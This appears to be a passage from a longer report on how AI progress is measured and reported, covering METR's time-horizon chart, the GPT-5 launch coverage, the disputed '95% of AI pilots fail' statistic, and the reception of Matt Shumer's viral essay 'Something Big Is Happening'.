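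A 50% success rate is also more useful to some users than to others. A programmer who checks the output before using it may save a great deal of time by keeping the good half and discarding the rest. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate closer to 99%. With b equal to 1, the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon properly. METR (2026) estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with mistakes in fewer than 1% of them. METR also points out that most work lasting months needs several people to cooperate, whereas all of its tasks are self-contained.

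The November 2026 update tested judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI hype, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR's chart is based mostly on tasks of that kind. The chart therefore probably rises faster than AI's usefulness at work where nobody can quickly say what a right answer is.

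Companies have begun to publish their own evidence. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal records, at 80% success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model as of 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

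The 26.7 hours is an estimate based on Epoch AI's index of models' general abilities, not a METR measurement. The index combines many tests, and critics told Naam that it might be the wrong basis. METR's last measured record at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes, in May. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by September, still some 32 times OpenAI's internal figure. So Naam's smaller ratios hold up even on METR's own numbers, but the larger ones probably depend a good deal on the extrapolation.

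Naam also discusses the objection that part of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have completed. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed at 94% of the rest. With b equal to 1, this requirement shortens the model's 80% horizon by a factor of four, but the same 15% shortens its 50% horizon by only about 30%. Results on real work therefore look much worse in comparisons at 80% success than in comparisons at 50%.

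OpenAI's report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), allows a comparison at a success rate nearer to 50%. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes three hours and b is 1, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work rose from about 54 minutes in March to just over two and a half hours in October. METR's working week is about 16 times the October figure.

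The same calculation gives a doubling time of about four and a half months, close to the pace of METR's chart. Naam concluded from the 80% figures for June to October that real progress is far slower than the chart implies and that the gap is widening. Both could be true, since the 80% horizon depends heavily on failures that have little to do with a task's length. OpenAI's staff may also have changed what they gave the models to do. The true gain was larger than measured if they delegated harder work as the models improved, and smaller if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

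Other employers' tests also found that models do much worse on real work than the chart suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Whether the gap is growing matters more to the growth argument than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant, real work will trail the chart by about 18 months at the recent pace, or three years at the original one, and people who prepared for the forecast will have been somewhat early. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, the chart is a poor guide to when AI will change anyone's job. OpenAI's comparison covers only seven months, which is too short to show whether the gap is widening.

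## GPT-5 and news coverage of AI in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, above the long-run trend, yet much of the coverage that month described AI progress as slowing or stalled. Eleven days after the launch, a report that few journalists could obtain gave doubters the statistic that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing.

### The launch and the complaints

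The public had waited a long time for GPT-5. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the delays that followed. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap, and in April he postponed GPT-5 again and released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini instead.

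Altman kept expectations high. At the launch he compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* (2025). *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) quotes him as seeing "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us" if OpenAI kept investing at a very high rate. AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) reported that observers were watching the release for signs of whether AI was advancing rapidly or had plateaued.

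Many users were disappointed within hours. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models, and a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons step by step. The router failed for part of the first day, so some hard questions went to the fast model. Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that people shared examples of simple mistakes in maths and geography. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had also shown charts with errors during the launch broadcast.

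Other users were angry because OpenAI had removed the older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression and missed its "warmth and understanding". Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. The complaint was sincere, but it was about the character of a product people used daily, and it provides very little evidence of how hard a problem the new model could solve.

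### Headlines about a slowdown

Critics took GPT-5's launch as proof that they had been right. "My work here is truly done," wrote Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that larger language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. A University of Edinburgh commentary on whether AI had just plateaued included speculation that the new reasoning model might only be a way of querying existing models repeatedly.

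The fullest version of the argument appeared in The New Yorker. In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called GPT-5 the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. He attributed the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. By late 2024, bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Companies therefore turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car and thought it would bring useful but narrow improvements.

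His description of the underlying research misled readers about what to expect. Newport wrote that the "scaling laws" in a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI might describe an aggressive curve shaped like a hockey stick. The law in that paper flattens. It relates the computing power used in training, C, to the model's loss, L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, roughly as

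L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Under the scaling laws, ten times the computing power reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by about 11%, and another tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by about 11% again. Each extra chip reduces the loss by less than the one before, even when the laws hold. A lower loss can still bring striking new abilities, as happened with GPT-4. After GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, insisted that the scaling laws still held.

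Marcus and Newport also made different claims. Marcus's post was about "pure scaling", and later progress doesn't refute his claim, because companies got much of it by training models to reason. Newport went further and asked whether AI might not get much better for some time. He expected steady but gradual advances over the next few years, and told his blog readers that they could safely stop paying attention to the technology leaders' claims for now.

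### What tests showed

GPT-5's test results in August were good but not spectacular. The forecaster Peter Wildeford found in *GPT-5* that the model was roughly level with Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions and barely ahead on a research test. Its gain in advanced mathematics was in line with the trend.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5* compares the model with three others released in June and July 2025, and with the best results recorded since.

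| Test | GPT-5 | Best of the three slightly older models | Best since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's overall index | 150 | 147 | 173 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10% | 16% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (easier visual puzzles) | 66% | 67% | 99% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 22% | 0% (one model tested) | 100% |

The first two columns show why reviewers were unimpressed, but the last shows that their disappointment was a poor guide. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on the index when it appeared, and later fell to 71st of 242.

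The reviewers were also comparing GPT-5 with models only weeks or months old. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.4 in the four months between o3 and GPT-5, which is easy to miss in conversation. Over the 29 months since GPT-4 it should grow about 17-fold, but it actually grew more than 30-fold, from about four minutes to 137. The same amount of progress looks smaller when it is spread over more releases. The public compared GPT-4 with a much weaker model, but had already seen much of GPT-5's improvement in o3, so GPT-5 was less surprising.

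In November, sceptics still had little reason to change their minds. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This was only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, and METR called the improvement on-trend. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and its successor reached about twelve by February. In January 2026 Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point in programming, because a small improvement had pushed the models over an "invisible capability line" and made many harder problems solvable. It was defensible in August to forecast little further improvement, but that forecast proved wrong within six months.

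### The report behind "95% of AI pilots fail"

On 18 August, Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada, 2025). The figure came from a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops technical standards for AI agents. Technology shares fell that week, and commentators partly blamed the report.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and other outlets copied Fortune's numbers.

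The 95% comes from a chart about custom AI tools, meaning tools built or bought for a specific task. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that had never run a pilot. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out in 2026 that the success rate among organisations that did run one was 25%.

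The mistake began with Challapally and colleagues, who make three different claims about the result. They call it a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", and write elsewhere that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" and that 5% of pilots are extracting millions in value. Headlines, several of which the technology writer Tim Sanders collected, added more claims. *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation*, in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, changed the claim again.

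| Where | What the 95% referred to |
|---|---|
| The report's chart | Organisations without a successful custom tool, most of which had never tried one |
| Fortune | Pilots that are failing |
| Forbes | All "enterprise AI" |
| TechSpot | AI implementations that don't increase profits |
| INSEAD Knowledge | Investments with no measurable returns |

Even the corrected figure of 25% is shaky. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. If it was three, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of organisations runs from about 1% to 16%. The report also defines success in two ways. Under the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and the effect on profit was measured six months after the pilot. Challapally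 and colleagues concede that six months may be too short for complex systems.

Wiblin calls the bar for success extremely high, but the first definition could also set a low bar, since it depends on what someone said in an interview. He also says the quarter that succeeded turned a profit, although productivity gains alone would have qualified. His employer urges people to take fast AI progress seriously, so he had a reason to dislike the headline, just as the people behind NANDA had a reason to like it. Challapally and colleagues concluded that corporate AI tools fail because they don't learn or remember, and recommended agent systems and frameworks such as NANDA's. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, raised NANDA's possible incentive three days after Fortune's first article, but saw no sign that anyone had skewed the results.

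The 5% success rate conflicted with other figures in Fortune's own article. Estrada reported that AI tools bought from specialist suppliers succeed about 67% of the time and tools built in-house a third as often, or about 22%. No mixture of the two can produce a success rate of 5%. The report itself gives 33% for in-house tools, which is half as often. Readers also heard little about the finding that least suited the headline. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools such as ChatGPT for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription.

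The report was hard to check because it was not publicly available when the story spread. The link led to a form for requesting a copy, and days later academics were still asking where to get one. Kahn's column noted that earlier surveys had found similar results without causing alarm. In 2023, for example, Capgemini reported that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. But Kahn also repeated the 95% figure and the inflated sample size.

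People kept citing the figure after it was criticised. In March 2026 Ferrazzi and Roberts (2026) wrote in Fortune that fewer than 5% of company pilots ever deliver measurable business value, and called the rest "AI Purgatory". Like the 1990s claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, the number appeared in many respectable places but had one source, though this time the error favoured the sceptics.

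Even if the 95% figure had been accurate, it would not have shown that AI progress had stalled. The research ran from January to June 2025, so many of the pilots must have used models from 2024. Companies can also fail to profit from a tool that is improving quickly, because they have to reorganise work around it first. Such failures would be a reason to doubt the growth argument's third premise, that the measured quantity matters, but not to doubt the trend itself.

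### Schrittwieser's reply

On 27 September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on Google DeepMind's game-playing systems, responded to talk of an AI slowdown in a post on his personal website. "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" compared commentators on AI with people who had treated Covid-19 as a remote possibility when a pandemic was already foreseeable from the case numbers. He argued that people notice AI still makes mistakes at programming and conclude that it will never do the job well, even though AI programming at all was science fiction a few years earlier.

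Schrittwieser cited METR's chart, on which the latest models were slightly above the trend. Because the chart is mostly about software, he also cited GDPval, a test that OpenAI had published that week. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations in nine industries set tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the answers of AI models and people without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. Schrittwieser noted that OpenAI had published a result in which a competitor's model beat its own.

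GDPval was a new test with only one round of results, so it supported his claim about how good the models already were much better than his claim about exponential growth. Its scores also can't go above 100%, the flaw that Splained found in Ethan Mollick's charts.

Schrittwieser then made testable forecasts. He expected models to work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of that year, and models to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

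Software engineers and others who discussed the essay online raised several objections:

- Covid-19 stopped growing exponentially, so his own example shows that such trends end.
- His argument cannot fail, because it predicts either a little progress or a lot.
- Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, when a forecaster could have drawn an equally confident line.
- Language models had already used most of the worthwhile text on the Internet, so the cheapest source of improvement was running out.
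- Real experts don't make the routine errors that models make, so a high test score does not make a model an expert.

The first and third objections are true of every exponential and do not help predict when this one will end, as Astral Codex Ten later argued about S-curves. The second is mistaken, because Schrittwieser gave dates. The objection about text was right about a limit on pre-training, but companies gained more from other kinds of training than critics expected. The last objection has held up best, because employers running their own tests still find a large gap between benchmark results and dependable work.

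His first forecast came true early on METR's measure, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, though only at a 50% success rate. The second arguably came true too. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons, though each comparison covered one well-defined piece of work, and a job involves much more.

Schrittwieser worked for Anthropic, which sells the technology, and that is a reason to check his evidence. In September 2025, the two tests he relied on came from METR, which was independent of Anthropic, and OpenAI, which competed with Anthropic.

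### Whom AI news quotes

Long before GPT-5, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to rate passages about AI from 30 years of The New York Times, beginning in 1986. Optimistic passages were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones throughout, though worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on jobs grew in the later years. One newspaper cannot represent the press, but using a single source keeps other factors fairly constant when comparing coverage over time.

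In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined who set the agenda in 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the people and organisations quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

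Many people working in AI believed that journalists were biased against it. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal (2020) tested this by running news articles through Google's sentiment-analysis software, which scores how positive or negative the wording is, and found no support for the claim. Their method does not separate the journalist's opinions from those of the people quoted. If an article quotes an excited executive at length and then doubts him in one dry sentence, the software will probably rate it as positive.

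Press coverage of AI seems to have become more negative after ChatGPT. When Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme, the largest group presented AI as an impending danger. Headlines are usually more dramatic than the articles beneath them, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also help a company's reputation as much as praise does, so counting positive and negative stories is a poor test of whether the press is promoting AI.

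Coverage of GPT-5 resembled what Brennen and his colleagues had found. Stories followed OpenAI's timetable, and Altman's replies to complaints on Reddit and X became the next day's stories. The critics also came from a small group. Marcus appeared in Axios and The New Yorker, and Newport took his argument to National Public Radio, saying GPT-5 was not the transformative technology people had been promised (Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered* reprints his remarks).

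### Why a trend is hard to report

Product launches are easier for newsrooms to cover than doubling times, which aren't tied to a date. A launch happens on a known day, the company supplies executives and figures, and reporters can try the product the same afternoon. METR's estimate for GPT-5 fell near a trend line published five months earlier, so the most accurate headline would have been that progress was continuing as before.

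Launches also encourage journalists to judge progress by comparing a product with its advertising. Axios observed that the more the companies promised, the greater the disappointment when a major release was more modest. GPT-5 was not an expert in everything, so reporters were right to say that Altman had oversold it. But a company that exaggerates more can make steady progress look like a stall.

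Journalists also try to be fair by quoting both sides. Axios reported Marcus's claim that scaling would not lead to AGI alongside Lightcap's claim that the scaling laws still held. These look contradictory but could both be true, because scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text and don't establish what level of prediction amounts to general intelligence. Neither man gave a number that a reader could check a year later. Attributing claims has a similar weakness. Fortune's headline accurately credited the 95% to an MIT report, but many outlets seem to have relied on the university's name instead of reading the study.

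People who distrust the AI companies complain that journalists amplify hype, while those who expect fast progress complain that journalists miss the trend. Newport thought the public had readily accepted chief executives' grand visions while dismissing sceptics as unrealistic. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* called the story of AI hitting a wall juicy but wrong, and an example of expectations shaping reality.

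The studies support the first complaint for the years before ChatGPT, and coverage in the months after GPT-5 supports the second. Both can be true because a newsroom that reports on AI launch by launch will repeat a company's promises before a release and its users' disappointment afterwards, without measuring progress at either point. Someone who read only the launch stories would have overestimated AI progress in July and underestimated it in September.

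One simple remedy would be to compare each model with the one from two years earlier. Epoch AI did something similar when it compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, and it found dramatic improvement both times. But its researchers had to use different tests for each step because the old ones had become too easy, and they called their own method naive. A reporter would have to explain all of this to readers who mostly wanted to know whether the new ChatGPT was good.

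## The viral essay "Something Big Is Happening", February 2026

Schrittwieser had used METR's chart and GDPval to defend the trend to readers who already followed AI. In February 2026 Matt Shumer made a similar case to a general audience. Shumer, who was 26, ran OthersideAI, which made an AI writing assistant, and invested in other AI start-ups. He posted his essay of nearly 5,000 words, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), on X around 10 February, and by the 12th it had been viewed more than 70 million times, according to X. In a New York Magazine interview, *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), he said he first wrote it for his parents, because other good writing on the subject was "written for nerds by nerds".

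### The argument, step by step

Shumer opens with February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas but most were not. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase and will be much bigger than Covid. He gives no growth rate for either, and relies on readers remembering that they once dismissed a warning that proved right.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Shumer writes that he now describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product that the AI has tested by clicking through it. He says this change has already reached programmers and will soon reach lawyers, accountants and doctors. He writes that people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 were right at the time, but that the free versions they still use are over a year out of date.

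According to a summary by the GitHub user SeanZoR (2026), Shumer wrote that AI could do ten-minute tasks about a year earlier and that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours. His starting figure is too low. METR's first study, in March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50 minutes, so the rise was sixfold, not thirtyfold. He cited METR's doubling time of seven months, perhaps shortening to four, and forecast how long AI would be able to work independently, which is a common misreading of METR's hours. The table compares his forecast with what each doubling time would give, starting from five hours.

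| After the essay | Shumer's forecast | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Days | 16 hours (2 working days) | 40 hours (1 working week) |
| 2 years | Weeks | 54 hours (7 working days) | 320 hours (2 working months) |
| 3 years | Month-long projects | 177 hours (1 working month) | 2,560 hours (over a working year) |

His forecast follows the slower pace. For all its alarming tone, the essay was cautious about the curve.

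Shumer next claims that AI now helps to build AI. He quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. He also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) had already called headlines that Codex "built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies used AI for similar tasks.

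Toward the end of the essay, Shumer repeats Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and writes that no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for the best version of Claude or ChatGPT, experiment with it for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt.

Of the steps in the table, only the timetable is based on a measured curve. The others are based on Shumer's experience, a law firm partner's opinion and statements by AI companies. Fortune published a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which omits METR's figures and the step about AI building AI. The warning and the advice are still coherent without them.

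The weakest part of the essay's argument is the move from programming to other professions. In the New York Magazine interview, Shumer supposed that today's model was at "level 50" in code and "level 20" in law, and that the next would reach 100 and 50. He made up these numbers as an illustration, and METR's chart cannot replace them with measurements because nearly all its tasks involve computing.

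### Eighty million views

Journalists and bloggers reported rising view counts for the essay. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* reported more than 60 million views on the Wednesday evening, and New York Magazine reported 73 million the next morning. A week later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson put the count at more than 80 million in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026).

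X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user opens it, and can count the same person several times. Many writers reported the views as people, reads or downloads. Fortune wrote in a photo caption that "more than 50 million people" had viewed the essay, and Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read it over 70 million times. Lanos, introducing a podcast reading of the essay, said people had downloaded the essay 80 million times. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users, which would be right only if every view came from a different person.

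SeanZoR recorded engagement with the post when it had 39.7 million views. There was about one like for every 650 views and one bookmark for every 370. Perhaps many people bookmarked the 5,000-word essay to read later. Likes and bookmarks don't show how many people read the essay, because they miss those who read to the end without pressing anything.

The evidence that the essay changed minds is anecdotal. Shumer said friends outside the technology industry had seen colleagues passing it around their offices. Olson linked it to nervous markets, but software shares had fallen earlier in the month, after Anthropic released plug-ins for its office tool Claude Cowork, and Shumer cites that fall in his Fortune version. Polls asking the same questions just before and just after the essay could have measured a change in opinion. Sales of AI subscriptions would be another test, since Shumer urged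 readers to buy one. With either measure, it would be hard to separate the essay's effect from that of the new models released only days earlier.

### Objections to the comparison and the forecast

Several technology commentators accepted that AI was advancing quickly but rejected the comparison with Covid. Coogan made this case in *AI Is Not Covid*, written for the technology talk show TBPN, which interviewed Shumer the same day. He noted that Covid cases eventually levelled off, and expected AI to reach society as a series of S-curves with bottlenecks between them. He also pointed out that anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone, whereas patients still want a human surgeon to operate on them. The surgeon example favours Coogan's argument, though, because Shumer was mainly warning people who work at screens, and he too expected work that needs physical presence or a licence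 to change more slowly.

Pavón, who teaches AI law, argued that AI, unlike a virus, has to get through procurement, regulation and liability rules. He also wrote that if the world is about to be transformed, the essay's advice to practice for an hour a day is "laughably inadequate". Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, confirmed the seven-month doubling time but called the analogy with February 2020 "fundamentally wrong".

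Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, disputed the essay's extrapolation from programming to other work. In *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (2026), he argued that computers can check code but not most other work, writing that there are "no compilers for law". Marcus makes the same point about METR's chart. This is the best objection to the essay, and the models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks support it.

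Kahn's argument about GDPval was less convincing. Human experts agreed with one another about the quality of AI answers only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn inferred that companies relying on automated checks might ship poor work in a third of cases. But a grader that disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily wrong, and this one did so only slightly more often than the experts disagreed with each other.

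Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, and complained that Shumer cited METR's chart without mentioning its 50% success rate or its focus on software. Marcus and Olson both cited another METR study, a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The trial dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models that impressed Shumer. It does give reason to doubt impressions like his, because Marcus notes that programmers in such a study can believe that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

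Shumer had tried to dismiss such critics in advance, writing that anyone who still thought AI was hitting a wall had not used the current models, had an incentive to play them down, or was relying on experience from 2024. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* is by a teacher of executives who fits none of these descriptions. He thought the new models were a significant improvement and used Claude Code heavily, though he had seen it make three basic mistakes on the day he was writing. He accepted most of Shumer's facts but argued that AI's ability to do a job does not determine when employers will hand it over.

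### Columnists, policy writers and the author's interests

Opinion writers disagreed about the essay even within the same political camp. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* reports that at the conservative Daily Wire, host Matt Walsh praised the essay while Washington bureau chief Tim Rice mocked it as an advertisement by a man who sells AI tools.

The Washington Post's Megan McArdle took the essay's success as evidence for its thesis. She argued that if AI-written "word salad" could convince so many people, they should expect AI to be very disruptive. But AI did not write the essay alone. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) describes how Shumer gave Claude years of other people's essays, talked through his views for an hour, wrote a first draft himself and then used Claude for criticism and wording. That shows AI is a useful editor, a much smaller claim than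 McArdle's.

Olson called the essay "more testimony than evidence". She cited Yale Budget Lab data showing no discernible disruption to the American labour market since ChatGPT's launch, and a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% of whom had cut jobs because of AI they had actually put to use. These figures undercut any claim that mass job losses had begun, but they can't refute a forecast for the next five years, because exponential growth can have little visible effect early on.

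Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, both of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the fearful tone of Shumer's essay. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they agreed that AI could do long, complex tasks at record speed. They saw a contradiction between Shumer's complaint that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and his story of building whole apps from a few sentences, which anyone could do. They worried that frightened voters would push legislators to restrict AI, and proposed tax credits for AI training and laws protecting access to computing. Their objections concern policy and tone, so a reader could accept Shumer's growth curve in full and still agree with them.

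Critics also questioned Shumer's motives and record. Pavón observed that the value of Shumer's company rises with the sense of urgency about AI, though he added that this does not make Shumer wrong. TBPN Digest lists his investments in the chip company Etched and in several start-ups that supply tools for AI agents. Marcus recalled that Shumer had once made apparently exaggerated claims about his own AI model, which others could not reproduce. Shumer disclosed near the top of the essay that he built and invested in AI companies, and the products he recommended were OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But he stood to gain from wider use of AI, and his reliability matters more than it would for a published dataset because readers have to trust his account of his working day.

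Amodei's forecast needs the same scrutiny. Fortune's *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast* (2026) reports that few executives there seemed to share it. A year earlier, Amodei had predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. That happened at Anthropic, but the share at other software companies was 25% to 40%.

### What practitioners recognised

People who used AI at work often defended the essay as a plain account of what they were seeing. *AI CEO warns AI's disruption will be 'much bigger' than COVID* (2026) quoted Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who strongly agreed with the essay. A blogger wrote in *Matt: Something Big* that Shumer had written the post they had wanted to write. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Something Big Is Happening* attributed the response to the essay's plain language about AI capability "moving faster than organizational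 readiness". Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended the essay on the speed of change but criticized AI's defenders for ignoring the technology's harms.

Even Marcus conceded that something had changed. A skilled programmer he knew said the essay matched his own experience, except that the models were right only "sometimes" and were close enough to reliable that people trusted them when they shouldn't. These accounts support Shumer's description of programming in early 2026. Most came from people who already worked with software or technology companies, so they could not confirm that nurses or accountants would soon have the same experience.

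### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecast in the essay | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does tasks lasting days within a year | Came true early on METR's measure: about 40 hours in November, at 50% success |
| Whatever "kind of works" in February works almost perfectly six months later | Did not hold in general: in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided |
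| The capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026 | Too vague to check |
| AI may build its successor autonomously in one to two years (Amodei) | Not yet due, though METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic |
| AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years (Amodei) | Not yet due |

The forecast based on the curve was the most accurate, and if anything it was too low. The forecast of near-perfection, which came from Shumer's impression of how quickly his tools improved, failed on reliability, as critics had predicted. The most frightening forecast, about jobs, runs until early 2031, and business and political leaders still disagreed about it in April. Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026) reported that Scale AI's chief executive ruled out a jobs "apocalypse" while Senator Mark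 Warner called the situation a "hair on fire" moment.

Shumer retreated from certainty within days. The essay's closing section is headed "What I know", but he later said that people deserved to know "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening", according to Briefly. A 20% chance would justify saving money and learning a new tool, but it would also mean that the disruption probably won't come on his timetable.

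### Why this essay spread

Shumer wrote as a son and a friend, addressed readers as "you" and told them that their own jobs were next. Earlier research gives some reason to think this approach matters. Trippenbach found that a focus on jobs scored far better with Americans than a focus on extinction, and Ward found that readers were slightly more concerned after a story about one person than after statistics. Shumer also gave readers something easy to do. The venture capitalist David Haber recommended the essay as career advice without mentioning the forecast, and he picked out a line about finishing a three-day analysis in an hour.

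The essay also spread for reasons unrelated to the writing. Shumer asked readers to share it, Fortune republished it, and people who despised it spread it by arguing about it. Nahman, a newsletter writer who thought Shumer was probably right on some points, noted in *The "world" according to AI pushers* that X pays users whose posts go viral and that no editor was required to ask how Shumer stood to benefit. The timing also helped, as new models were coming out, software shares were falling and many people were trying Claude Code for the first time.

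The success of one essay among countless posts about AI cannot show which of these causes mattered most. The version on X included METR's figures, so its view count does not show whether readers cared about the curve. Researchers could use the two published versions in a survey experiment, giving one group the full essay and another the Fortune version, which has no growth curve, and comparing how soon readers in each group expect AI to change their work.

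## Investors and AI shares, 2025 to 2026

Shumer asked his readers to spend $20 a month and an hour a day on AI, while AI companies and their suppliers were asking investors for hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors who agree have to believe that customers will pay for better AI, that demand for computing will grow fast enough to fill the new data centres, and that the profits will go to the companies whose shares or bonds they hold. AI can therefore improve as fast as enthusiasts predict and its investors can still lose money, as investors in solar power did.

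### What two or five years of doubling are worth

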